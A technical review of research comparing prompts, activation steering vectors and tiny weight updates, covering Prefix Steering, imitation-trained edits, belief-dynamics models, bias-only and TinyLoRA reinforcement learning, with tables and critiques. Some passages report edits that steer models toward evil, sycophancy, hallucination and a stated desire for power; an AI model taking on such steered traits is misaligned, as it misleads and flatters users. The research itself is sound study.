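Zhu and Zhu then tested a looser version of the idea with ordinary difference-of-means vectors. Their method, Prefix Steering (unrelated to prefix tuning), applies a vector over a short span that starts at the last prompt token. The one-token version edits only that token, while the five-token version also edits the first four generated tokens and so isn't prompt-only. Their "full steering" starts at the same token and continues to the end of the response, so unlike a full-sequence intervention, it doesn't edit the earlier prompt tokens.

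The vectors for safety, sentiment and politeness were each computed from the last-token representations of 100 positive and 100 negative examples. The vectors for two answer formats were computed from 50 maths problems by subtracting the average representation without a format instruction from the average with one. This difference is the written instruction's average effect on the last prompt token, so adding it is a direct attempt to reproduce that effect.

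The theorem only loosely supports these vectors. Zhu and Zhu solved for an r that approximately matched a safety prompt's effect across all the heads in a layer, then compared it with the difference-of-means vector. They call such directions "highly correlated" in the main text, but more cautiously describe "partial directional alignment" in the appendix.

The tests used Qwen3 1.7B and 14B and OLMo 3 7B and 32B. Zhu and Zhu applied each vector both by adding it to the hidden representation and by using COAST, which rotates the representation to a chosen angle from the vector without changing the representation's length. They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, or with accuracy on the MATH-500 problems.

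| Task | Wanted behaviour | Ability test | Prompting compared with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Refuse harmful requests | MMLU-Pro | Steering gives stronger control |
| Sentiment | Respond positively to negative text | MMLU-Pro | Prompting does well |
| Politeness | Respond politely to impolite text | MMLU-Pro | Prompting does well |
| Boxed answer | Put the final answer in a box | MATH-500 | Prompting does well |
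| Plain answer | Write the final answer as plain text | MATH-500 | Steering gives stronger control |

Editing one or five tokens often kept much of full steering's control and preserved more of the model's ability, though full steering still gave the strongest control in some cases. On OLMo 3 7B, editing one token generally preserved the most ability, while editing five gave more control. Gradually weakening the vector, or adapting its strength at each token, didn't consistently work better than simply stopping the steering early. Zhu and Zhu present these results in charts without tables of scores, so small differences are hard to judge.

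The paper's explanation for the two format tasks is that the models may already prefer to box mathematical answers. An instruction to use plain text has to override that preference, while an instruction to use a box does not. The comparison may also favour steering, because the prompts were only a sentence or two long and had no reported tuning, whereas the vectors' layer and strength were chosen on 50 examples.

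The comparison between short and full steering has fewer confounds. Both use the same vector at the same layer, so neither parameter count nor a training objective can explain the difference. Strength might explain part of it. Zhu and Zhu added vectors at only 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the typical length of a hidden representation, and the best strength for full steering could lie between two of these values.

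It isn't surprising that one edit can cause a refusal. In one example, the model starts with "Sorry", and a refusal follows naturally from that word. The format results are more informative because the wanted format comes at the end of a solution that can run to 4,096 tokens. The model may still be attending to the edited token's keys and values, which remain in the cache, or the edit may change the early text, which then leads to the format. Zhu and Zhu say their experiments don't distinguish between a lasting internal state and an effect carried by the text. Restoring the original cache entries after the first few words would help to separate the two, because any remaining effect would have to come from what the model had written since the edit.

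### Trading positions for strength

A stronger edit at one position can partly replace weaker edits at several. If the edits add λr at a set of positions, Zhu and Zhu's rule for a single replacement edit is

β = λ × (total attention weight on all the edited positions) / (attention weight on the chosen position)

If k positions receive equal attention, an edit to only one of them needs strength kλ. If two positions receive one quarter and three quarters of the attention, the edit needs strength 4λ at the first position or 4λ/3 at the second.

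The rule makes the edits contribute the same total to the head's output if attention stays the same. Adding r usually also changes the keys, which shifts attention. The bound on the resulting error is proportional to the change that r makes to the attention score, and it includes a term that grows with the square of the strength. The guarantee is therefore weak when one edit replaces many, because that edit must be much stronger. With equal attention, replacing 128 edits of strength 0.1 would take one edit of strength 12.8.

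In a test on OLMo 3 7B with 128 edited positions, the strength given by the rule produced the lowest average attention error of those tried. That strength may not be the best for controlling behaviour, because repeated edits also change the representations that follow, and a perfect copy of full steering could reproduce the damage that steering does. Zhu and Zhu therefore chose the strengths for the behavioural tests by experiment.

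### Training an edit to copy a prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measure how a prompt changes a model's hidden representations and train an edit to imitate that change. They first have the model answer a question with a steering prompt, such as an instruction to be flattering. They then run the same answer through the model with and without that prompt. The difference between the two hidden representations of each answer token is the prompt's intervention on that token.

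In Llama-3.2-3B, the size of this difference varied widely. It was large at sentence markers and at points where the answer could turn towards flattery or away from it, but tiny at many other tokens. A constant steering vector pushes equally hard everywhere. Heyman and Vandeputte let the strength depend on the token instead:

h becomes h + α max(0, w · h + b) z

The vector z sets the direction of the edit, w and b determine its strength for each token, and α scales every edit. Without the maximum, this would be a rank-1 DiReFT edit. This method has about twice as many trained parameters as a plain vector.

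A prompt-only edit gets some of this variation from attention, but Heyman and Vandeputte edit the response tokens directly, so their method has to learn it.

Heyman and Vandeputte compare language modelling on the prompted answers with an imitation objective, which minimises the squared difference between the hidden representations in the edited and prompted runs, at the edited layer and all later ones. Imitation provides thousands of target values per token, whereas language modelling provides only the next token as a target. For the personality tests, they trained only on answers that judges rated as coherent and successfully steered, so the edit could in principle do better than the prompt whose effect it reproduces.

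Those tests covered evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The table gives the average trait score out of 100 at the same coherence as prompting.

| Edit | Objective | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, constant strength | Language modelling | 42.9 | 44.0 | 51.8 |
| One layer, constant strength | Imitation | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| One layer, varying strength | Language modelling | 52.6 | 45.0 | 59.1 |
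| One layer, varying strength | Imitation | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Every layer, constant strength | Language modelling | 85.6 | 85.9 | 73.6 |
| Every layer, constant strength | Imitation | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Every layer, varying strength | Language modelling | 94.4 | 82.3 | 65.7 |
| Every layer, varying strength | Imitation | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Written prompt | none | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

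With imitation in one layer, varying the strength adds between 9.4 and 24.6 points. Editing every layer adds much more, between 34.8 and 41.2 points even at constant strength. Varying the strength has no consistent benefit when every layer is edited. But editing every layer also multiplies the number of trained parameters, so the experiment can't separate the effect of editing more layers from the effect of training more parameters.

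Constant edits may work because later layers reshape them. Single-layer edits left the representations at the edited layer further from the prompted ones than no edit did, but the representations came closer in later layers. The edit trained to imitate the prompt, applied in every layer with varying strength, followed the prompt closely. From layer 10 of Llama-3.2-3B onwards, its representations were closer to those produced by the sycophancy prompt than were those produced by other prompts asking for the same trait.

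That edit also beat written prompts on the two AxBench concept lists for layer 20, scoring 0.871 against 0.731 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 against 1.075 on Gemma-2-9B. On the 2B model, however, its answers became noticeably less relevant to the request. Imitation is also sometimes a worse objective than language modelling. For a constant vector in one layer, switching to imitation raised the score from 0.633 to 0.903 on the 9B model but lowered it from 0.504 to 0.311 on the 2B model.

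IFEval tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check. On some of its formatting instructions, prompting succeeded 85.7% of the time with Gemma-2-9B, compared with 71.9% for the best edit without a prompt. The best edits beat prompting on Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. Five of the twelve instruction types need extra information, such as how many sections to write. A prompt can state the number, but a single vector trained for each instruction type cannot supply it.

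Varying strength scored much higher than constant strength on IFEval, but the constant vectors may have been too weak for a fair comparison. With language modelling in one layer, varying strength scored between 54.9% and 66.1% on the four models, while constant strength scored between 10.7% and 19.0%. Heyman and Vandeputte fixed the overall factor α at 1, and on three models the constant vector scored within two points of no steering. AxBench's original steering vector also failed with a fixed factor of 1.

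### Prompts and vectors as evidence

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) explains the similarity between prompting and steering in terms of belief. A belief is the probability that a model's behaviour implies for some latent concept, such as a persona it should adopt. Examples in the prompt and steering vectors can both raise that probability.

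Their model predicts an S-shaped curve as the number of examples, N, increases, and steering shifts the curve. In simplified form,

log-odds of the concept = b + gN^p + sm

where m is the steering strength and b, g, p and s are constants fitted to the model's behaviour. Suppose b is −4, g is 1 and p is one half. Without steering, it takes 16 examples to bring the log-odds to zero, which means a probability of 50%. If a vector adds 2, four examples are enough. Small changes also matter most near the middle of the curve, where raising the log-odds from −1 to 1 raises the probability from 27% to 73%.

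Bigelow and colleagues tested the account mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but also on a Qwen and a Gemma model of similar size. They fitted it at some steering strengths and used it to predict behaviour at others. The observed curves were S-shaped, and steering shifted them as expected.

On this account, one reason a brief edit might last is that, if it changes the opening of a response, that opening becomes further evidence for the same concept. But a single probability can't describe everything that steering does. On Qwen2.5-32B, Bao and colleagues' full-sequence and prompt-only vectors added about the same amount of the concept to maths answers, but the full-sequence vectors reduced accuracy far more.

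### Can a full-sequence vector move to fewer tokens?

Bao and colleagues write that full-sequence vectors, including difference-of-means vectors, "cannot be trivially converted" into prompt-only ones. Zhu and Zhu seem to contradict this, because they apply difference-of-means vectors only at the last prompt token and often keep much of the control.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as trivial. Bao and colleagues object that using a converted vector requires choosing a new factor, which their own training method avoids. Zhu and Zhu do choose both the strength and the layer by testing, for each combination of model and behaviour.

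Bao and colleagues also argue that the two kinds of vector have different optimal directions. Their trained vectors do point in different directions, but a full-sequence vector might still work at fewer positions with a suitable strength.

The one-token version also applies Zhu and Zhu's vectors to the last prompt token, whose representations they were derived from. Bao and colleagues trained their full-sequence vectors while applying them to every token, so the directions may depend on repeated edits throughout the response.

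The tasks differ just as much. A chat model already refuses requests and boxes answers, whereas AxBench requires it to work an unrelated concept into its answer. Difference-of-means vectors did poorly on AxBench even when applied throughout the text, so success at refusals gives little reason to expect them to do well there when they edit only one token. Bao and colleagues leave untrained vectors to future work, and neither paper tests its vectors on the other's tasks.

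It is unclear whether a vector trained on the full sequence can work when applied only at the last prompt token. A direct test could apply Bao and colleagues' existing vectors there at a wide range of strengths, including the much higher ones that Zhu and Zhu's rule suggests. If those vectors failed at every strength while newly trained vectors succeeded at the same token, the direction itself would have to depend on position.

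## How few trained parameters are enough, in activations or in weights

A steering vector applied to every token has an exact equivalent in the model's weights, so activation edits and weight updates can be compared by their number of trained parameters, from one to billions.

### When a vector is a weight update

A linear layer computes Wx + b from its input x. Xu and colleagues write a change to both parts as

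(W + m₁ΔW)x + (b + m₂Δb)

so the layer's output changes by

m₁ΔWx + m₂Δb

The numbers m₁ and m₂ set the strength of the change and can vary while the model runs. Fine-tuning the whole layer trains both ΔW and Δb. LoRA trains only ΔW = BA, and a steering vector uses only Δb.

The output of the down-projection, the last matrix in a feed-forward block, is added to the residual stream. Adding a vector v to its bias therefore adds v to every token's hidden representation after that layer. Llama models have no bias there, but an engineer can add one. Gemma-2 rescales the block's output before adding it to the stream, so an engineer has to add v after the rescaling.

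Suppose two tokens have inputs x₁ = (2, 1) and x₂ = (0, 1). Adding the vector (1, 0) to both outputs moves each one unit to the right. A rank-1 LoRA update with B = (1, 0)ᵀ and A = (1, −1) gives Ax₁ = 1 and Ax₂ = −1, so it moves the first output one unit to the right and the second one unit to the left. Both edits move the outputs along a single direction, but with LoRA the distance and sign depend on the input.

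Now suppose the vector should act only on the first token. A weight update with A = (0.5, 0) has the same effect as the vector on these two tokens, since Ax₁ = 1 and Ax₂ = 0. But if the input (2, 1) occurs again in the response, the new weights will change that token too, because a weight matrix gives the same output for the same input at every position. So engineers generally can't merge a prompt-only edit into the weights, and the software has to apply it separately while processing the prompt.

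LoReFT cannot be merged into the down-projection matrix, even when it edits every token. Its edit depends on the whole hidden representation, part of which comes from earlier layers and bypasses that matrix.

### Measuring preference and utility

Xu and colleagues use two measures to compare edits of different forms. Each question comes with two answers, one that shows the wanted concept and one that doesn't. Let P₊ and P₋ be the probabilities that the model gives them. Preference is the model's leaning towards the concept:

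preference log-odds = log(P₊ / P₋)

Utility is its ability to give a proper answer of either kind:

utility log-odds = log[(P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)]

The formulas assume that utility and preference are independent, so P₊ is the probability of a proper answer (utility) multiplied by the probability of leaning towards the concept (preference). Dividing P₊ by P₋ then cancels the utility, and adding them cancels the preference.

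If P₊ is 0.02 and P₋ is 0.06, the preference log-odds are −1.1 and the utility log-odds are −2.4. An edit that swaps the two probabilities raises preference to 1.1 and leaves utility unchanged. A stronger edit might change P₊ to 0.009 and P₋ to 0.001. This raises preference to 2.2 but lowers utility to −4.6, because the probability of other text has risen from 0.92 to 0.99.

Some of that other text may be good. The utility measure counts only two particular answers, so an edit that makes the model say the same thing in different words looks harmful. Xu and colleagues also sometimes use the average loss per token, to avoid penalizing long answers. If that average is 0.5 for both answers, the two "probabilities" are 0.61 each and sum to more than 1, which leaves the utility formula undefined.

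They varied the strength m of each edit on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Preference rose in a nearly straight line at first, then bent and flattened out. Utility was highest near m = 0 and fell in both directions. Their explanation is that hidden representations normally stay close to a limited region that the later layers can process, and a strong edit pushes them out of it. For positive m, they describe the loss with a decay factor

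D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)² / L)^(−p)

and fit preference as (αm + β)D(m) + b and utility as β_u D(m) + b_u. The other symbols are constants fitted to the data.

With α = 1, β = −4, p = 1, L = 100, β_u = 3 and all other parameters zero, raising m from 0 to 10 raises preference from −4 to 3 and lowers utility from 3 to 1.5. Raising m further to 20 adds only 0.2 to preference but lowers utility by another 0.9. An edit of any form would then have a range of useful strengths, and strengthening it beyond that range would mostly lower utility.

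The curves fit very well, with R² above 0.95 in most cases. But the preference curve has nine constants, partly because the decay factor has separate ones for positive and negative m, and a smooth curve with that many constants will fit many shapes. Xu and colleagues also refitted the curves on the test questions, which is easier than predicting the test results from the original fit. The fits are good evidence that the three forms behave alike, but they only weakly support the region of normal representations, which nobody measured.

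### Fifty million numbers against a few thousand

The same paper tests the effect of parameter count fairly directly. In Gemma-2-9B, the down-projection has 14,336 inputs and 3,584 outputs. Training all of it plus a bias involves about 51 million parameters, a rank-4 LoRA update would involve 71,680, and a vector involves 3,584. Xu and colleagues trained all three forms at layer 20 of Gemma and layer 14 of Qwen, each with several objectives.

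One of these, SPLIT, is their own. If L₊ and L₋ are the language-modelling losses on the two answers, the SPLIT loss is

λ₊L₊ + λ₋L₋ + γ max(0, θ − (L₋ − L₊))

The first two terms keep both kinds of answer likely, which protects utility. The third term raises the preference log-odds, L₋ − L₊, until they reach a chosen margin θ. The table lists overall steering scores for ten AxBench concepts.

| Form of edit | Gemma, language modelling | Gemma, RePS | Gemma, SPLIT | Qwen, language modelling | Qwen, RePS | Qwen, SPLIT |
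|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole matrix | 1.45 | 1.64 | 1.62 | 1.13 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| LoRA | 1.52 | 1.65 | 1.64 | 1.32 | 1.40 | 1.64 |
| Vector | 1.45 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.58 | 1.64 | 1.65 |

The whole-matrix update trains over 14,000 times as many numbers as the vector on Gemma, but does no better overall. The vector averages 1.59 over the six columns, LoRA 1.53 and the whole matrix 1.45. Each score comes from only 80 answers, so gaps of 0.1 could easily be chance, but any advantage of larger updates that these scores missed would have to be very small. A fourth objective, based on BiPO, failed on Gemma with all three forms, scoring between 0.56 and 0.63, compared with 0.50 without any edit.

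(These scores are much higher than AxBench's usual ones. Xu and colleagues tested on instructions held back from the training set, which resemble the training data more than AxBench's own test does.)

The two other tests gave similar results. Trained edits of every form scored between 88% and 100% on classifying psychopathic tendencies, compared with 50% for an unedited model. On a 4-point scale for stated desire for power, edits trained with the three objectives in the table scored between 3.05 and 3.66, whatever their form. The BiPO-based edits failed here too, scoring between 1.87 and 1.93 on Gemma, compared with 1.87 with no edit. The claim that SPLIT consistently beats the other objectives is a little too strong, because RePS scores slightly higher in two of the three rows in the Gemma columns.

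### One vector per layer on maths

Adding biochemistry to an answer or stating an attitude takes little skill, so maths is a better test of whether a small edit has enough capacity. LoReFT, with about two million trained parameters, did worse than LoRA on arithmetic, which might suggest that such tasks need more.

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, trained one constant vector per layer, added to that layer's output at every token. On Llama-3.1-8B this takes 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, about 0.0016% of the model. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding every attempt that put the right answer in a box, and trained rank-4 LoRA updates and whole models the same way. The table gives accuracy in per cent when the training and test problems come from the same dataset. MATH consists of competition problems and is harder than GSM8K.

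| Model | Dataset | Untrained | Vectors | LoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 73.8 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3 | 79.9 | 85.4 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.1 | 70.4 | 74.2 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5 | 51.4 | 53.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7 | 65.3 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
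| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.8 | 22.1 | 24.3 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 32.5 | 50.8 | 50.4 | 52.4 |

The vectors come within about seven points of full training in every case, and sometimes match or beat it. The near-zero starting scores are somewhat suspect, because a model that solves under 2% of grade-school problems before training and over 70% afterwards was probably failing to box its answers or stop writing more than it was failing at arithmetic. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's gain of 21 points on GSM8K is more convincing because that model had already learned to follow such instructions.

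The vectors seem to lack some capacity. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they fall 5.2 to 6.6 points short of full training, while LoRA falls only 1.1 short. Sinii and colleagues overstate the result when they write that LoRA always closes the remaining gap, because LoRA is still 3.1 points behind on MATH with Llama-3.1-8B. They also searched only a narrow range of training settings, which may be why training every weight of Qwen2.5-1.5B did worse on MATH than training a few vectors.

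Cutting down to one layer reduces performance more. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained a vector in one layer at a time, again by reinforcement learning. Vectors in most layers improved on the starting model, but none matched a full set. Several did match it when the model always picked its most likely next token instead of sampling. According to the paper, a single vector steers the model in the right direction but leaves it too uncertain about each token, so random sampling still leads to mistakes.

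### Thirteen numbers

LoRA has a minimum size, because even at rank 1 its two matrices are as long as the layer is wide. For Llama-3 8B the minimum is about three million numbers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, got below it with a method called TinyLoRA:

W becomes W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from a singular value decomposition, which splits W into directions ordered by how strongly W acts along them. TinyLoRA keeps the top two. Each P is a fixed random 2-by-2 matrix, and training changes only the numbers v₁ to v_u, which determine how the two directions mix. Several weight matrices can share the same numbers. Qwen2.5-7B has 196 weight matrices to update, so with 13 trained numbers, about 15 matrices share each one.

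The update still changes weights all over the model. It just can't choose how, apart from moving along 13 preset directions.

Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models on difficult maths problems, then tested them on six maths benchmarks. The table shows the average accuracy in per cent, with the number of trained parameters in brackets.

| Model | Untrained | Smallest update | Next size | Larger | Around 100,000 | All weights |
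|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 (16) | 45.0 (252) | 46.1 (504) | 46.9 (129,024) | 48.0 |
| 7B Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 (13) | 53.2 (196) | 54.4 (392) | 54.6 (100,352) | 55.2 |
| 7B Math | 37.2 | – | 43.7 (196) | 52.8 (392) | 55.0 (100,352) | 59.5 |

On the 7B Instruct model, training 13 parameters yields two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion, and training 196 yields 87% of it. Training another 100,000 beyond the first few hundred adds little. The Math model needs more parameters, and even with 100,352 it scores 4.5 points below full training. Morris and colleagues took the first and last columns from another paper, so small gaps between those columns and the rest may come from differences in testing.

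The number of trained parameters needed depends a lot on the model. Llama-3 needed about ten times as many as Qwen to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5% of their best score.

### Reinforcement learning and examples at the same size

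Morris and colleagues also trained TinyLoRA updates on GSM8K's example solutions, using the ordinary language-modelling loss. With 13 trained parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91% after reinforcement learning and 83% after training on examples. With 120 parameters, the scores were 95% and 84%. Training on examples worked best with at least a million parameters, and Morris and colleagues estimate that it needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

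It is less clear how much either kind of training improved the model. Morris and colleagues give its starting accuracy on GSM8K as 76%, but their table of harder benchmarks lists 88.2% for the same model and 76.0% for the 3B one. If 88.2% is right, training 13 parameters with reinforcement learning raised accuracy by about three points, and training on examples lowered it. The gaps of 8 and 11 points between the two kinds of training don't depend on the baseline.

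Parameter count and location can't explain those gaps either, because the update has the same form and size in both cases. But the training text differs as well as the loss. In reinforcement learning the model learns from its own solutions, while the examples used in supervised fine-tuning came from elsewhere. Training on the model's own correct solutions with the language-modelling loss would separate the effect of the text from that of the loss, and Morris and colleagues say this might change their results.

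### Less to store, or less to learn

Morris and colleagues explain the gap by how much information each training signal gives the model to store. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, so four attempts at each problem over three passes through the data give at most 12 bits per problem. An example solution with 100 tokens and an average loss of 0.5 nats per token contains about 72 bits, most of which concern wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is right. The loss counts every token equally, so a tiny update has to use its capacity for phrasing as well as method. In reinforcement learning, irrelevant features of the attempts vary at random and tend to cancel out.

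The bit counts differ by only a factor of six in this example, which is too little to explain a factor of 100 to 1,000. The update also can't be storing the rewards one by one, because 13 numbers at 16 bits each hold 208 bits, while 12 bits for each of GSM8K's 7,500 training problems comes to 90,000. It can only hold something that helps with most problems at once, and that must already exist in the model for training to find it with 13 numbers.

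Sinii and colleagues favour the other explanation, that the model can already solve the problems and training makes it use that ability more reliably, for instance by writing longer solutions or checking steps. Their argument is partly circular, because it assumes that a vector can only amplify what is already in the network. They also looked for the words that each trained vector points towards. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the vector at layer 17 pointed towards words like "correctness", and the one at layer 30 towards "because" and "therefore". These fit the explanation, but the vector at layer 2 fits it less clearly, since it pointed towards programming terms and the names of people and places.

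*Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to distrust such word lists. The effective vectors were in the lower and middle layers of Qwen3-4B, and they aligned with no particular words, much like random directions. The vectors aligned with words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" only near the output, where they worked less well.

Cai and colleagues' main experiment is better evidence. They trained a model by reinforcement learning, then froze the original model and trained one vector in each of 16 layers to imitate the reinforcement-trained one. On Qwen3-4B, this takes 40,960 trained parameters. The vectors recovered over 85% of the gain from reinforcement learning in most cases, across models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and tasks in maths, science, code and instruction following.

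In one method, the vectors learned to match the trained model's probabilities for each token in solutions written by the original model. In the other, they learned from solutions written by the trained model, using the ordinary language-modelling loss. Both worked about equally well. So a small edit can learn to reason from full, token-by-token examples, which is hard to square with the information explanation unless something else about the examples matters. These examples came from a close relative of the model, so they contained little unfamiliar wording to learn.

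When the examples came from other models, the vectors did much worse and some runs collapsed. With solutions close to the model's own, vectors, LoRA and full training scored about the same, but with more distant ones, full training did best, followed by LoRA and then the vectors. Capacity therefore becomes a limit when the target is far from what the model already does.

However, the amount of data grew along with the distance. The more distant solutions came from sets of 1.4 million and 3.2 million examples, written by models such as DeepSeek-R1. The ranking would look the same if LoRA and the vectors lacked the capacity for that much text. Morris and colleagues mention a 2025 finding by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab that LoRA can match full fine-tuning even at rank 1, which fits either explanation as long as the training requires little. Separating the effect of distance from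 that of data volume would require a series of runs on increasing numbers of examples from one source.

### Does the form of the edit matter at equal size?

A constant vector has few parameters and also can't respond to the input, so its failures could come from either. Cai and colleagues tried to separate the two near the output, where constant vectors work badly. They replaced the vector with

h becomes h + Bσ(Ah)

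where σ squeezes its input into a range from 0 to 1. At rank 1 this adds the same direction B to every token, but with a strength that depends on the token. It improved results in all four of the late layers they tried. A control with the same number of trained parameters and a constant strength didn't reproduce the improvement, so at this depth the response to the input matters more than the count. Raising the rank to 16 brought the edit close to full training of the layer.

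Constant vectors may do well in earlier layers because later layers can turn the same added vector into different effects on different tokens. Many different vectors also seem to work. After training one set of vectors on science questions with a 1.5B model, Cai and colleagues trained seven more sets, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The model scored 67.5% with the first set and 62.0% with the eighth. If many directions work similarly well, it is less surprising that a few random ones are enough for TinyLoRA.

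Image generators show a similar pattern. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) tested how well steering vectors and a LoRA update of the same size could reproduce the changes made by a larger training run. LoRA had no detectable advantage when that run used reinforcement learning, but it recovered more when the run used DreamBooth, a supervised method for teaching a generator a particular subject from a few pictures. In the same paper, vectors trained directly by reinforcement learning produced larger gains than the fully trained models did.

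### New facts and unfamiliar formats

The two explanations predict different results for facts the model doesn't know. If small edits only bring out existing abilities, they should fail to teach even one new fact, whatever the training signal. If storage is the limit, a small edit should learn a few facts from examples and then reach its capacity. A random eight-digit number contains about 27 bits, so in principle 13 trained parameters could hold several. Reinforcement learning would not help under either explanation, because the model would have to guess the number, a one in a hundred million chance, before it could earn a reward.

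None of these reasoning experiments teaches new facts. The closest evidence is the recitation test in *ReFT*, where an edit with 4,097 trained numbers stored up to 128 random tokens. If the tokens were drawn evenly from the model's vocabulary of 32,000, they contain about 1,900 bits that the model can't have known beforehand. So a small activation edit can store new content, but inefficiently, since 1,900 bits is about 3% of what the edit could hold at 16 bits per number. It stored 16 times as many tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, which the model already knew.

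Reinforcement learning can teach a format only if the model sometimes produces it by chance, however many parameters are trained. Even rare successes can be enough to start from. Qwen2.5-1.5B earned a reward on only 0.6% of its attempts at GSM8K before training, but with the settings in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, 128 problems and 16 attempts at each, that would still give about 13 rewarded answers per update. Training on examples can demonstrate a format the model never produces, but the results with distant teachers suggest that a constant vector would struggle with it before other kinds of edit did. A fair test would use invented facts and an invented format, which no model could have seen in training, and would train vectors and LoRA updates of equal size on a growing number of examples.
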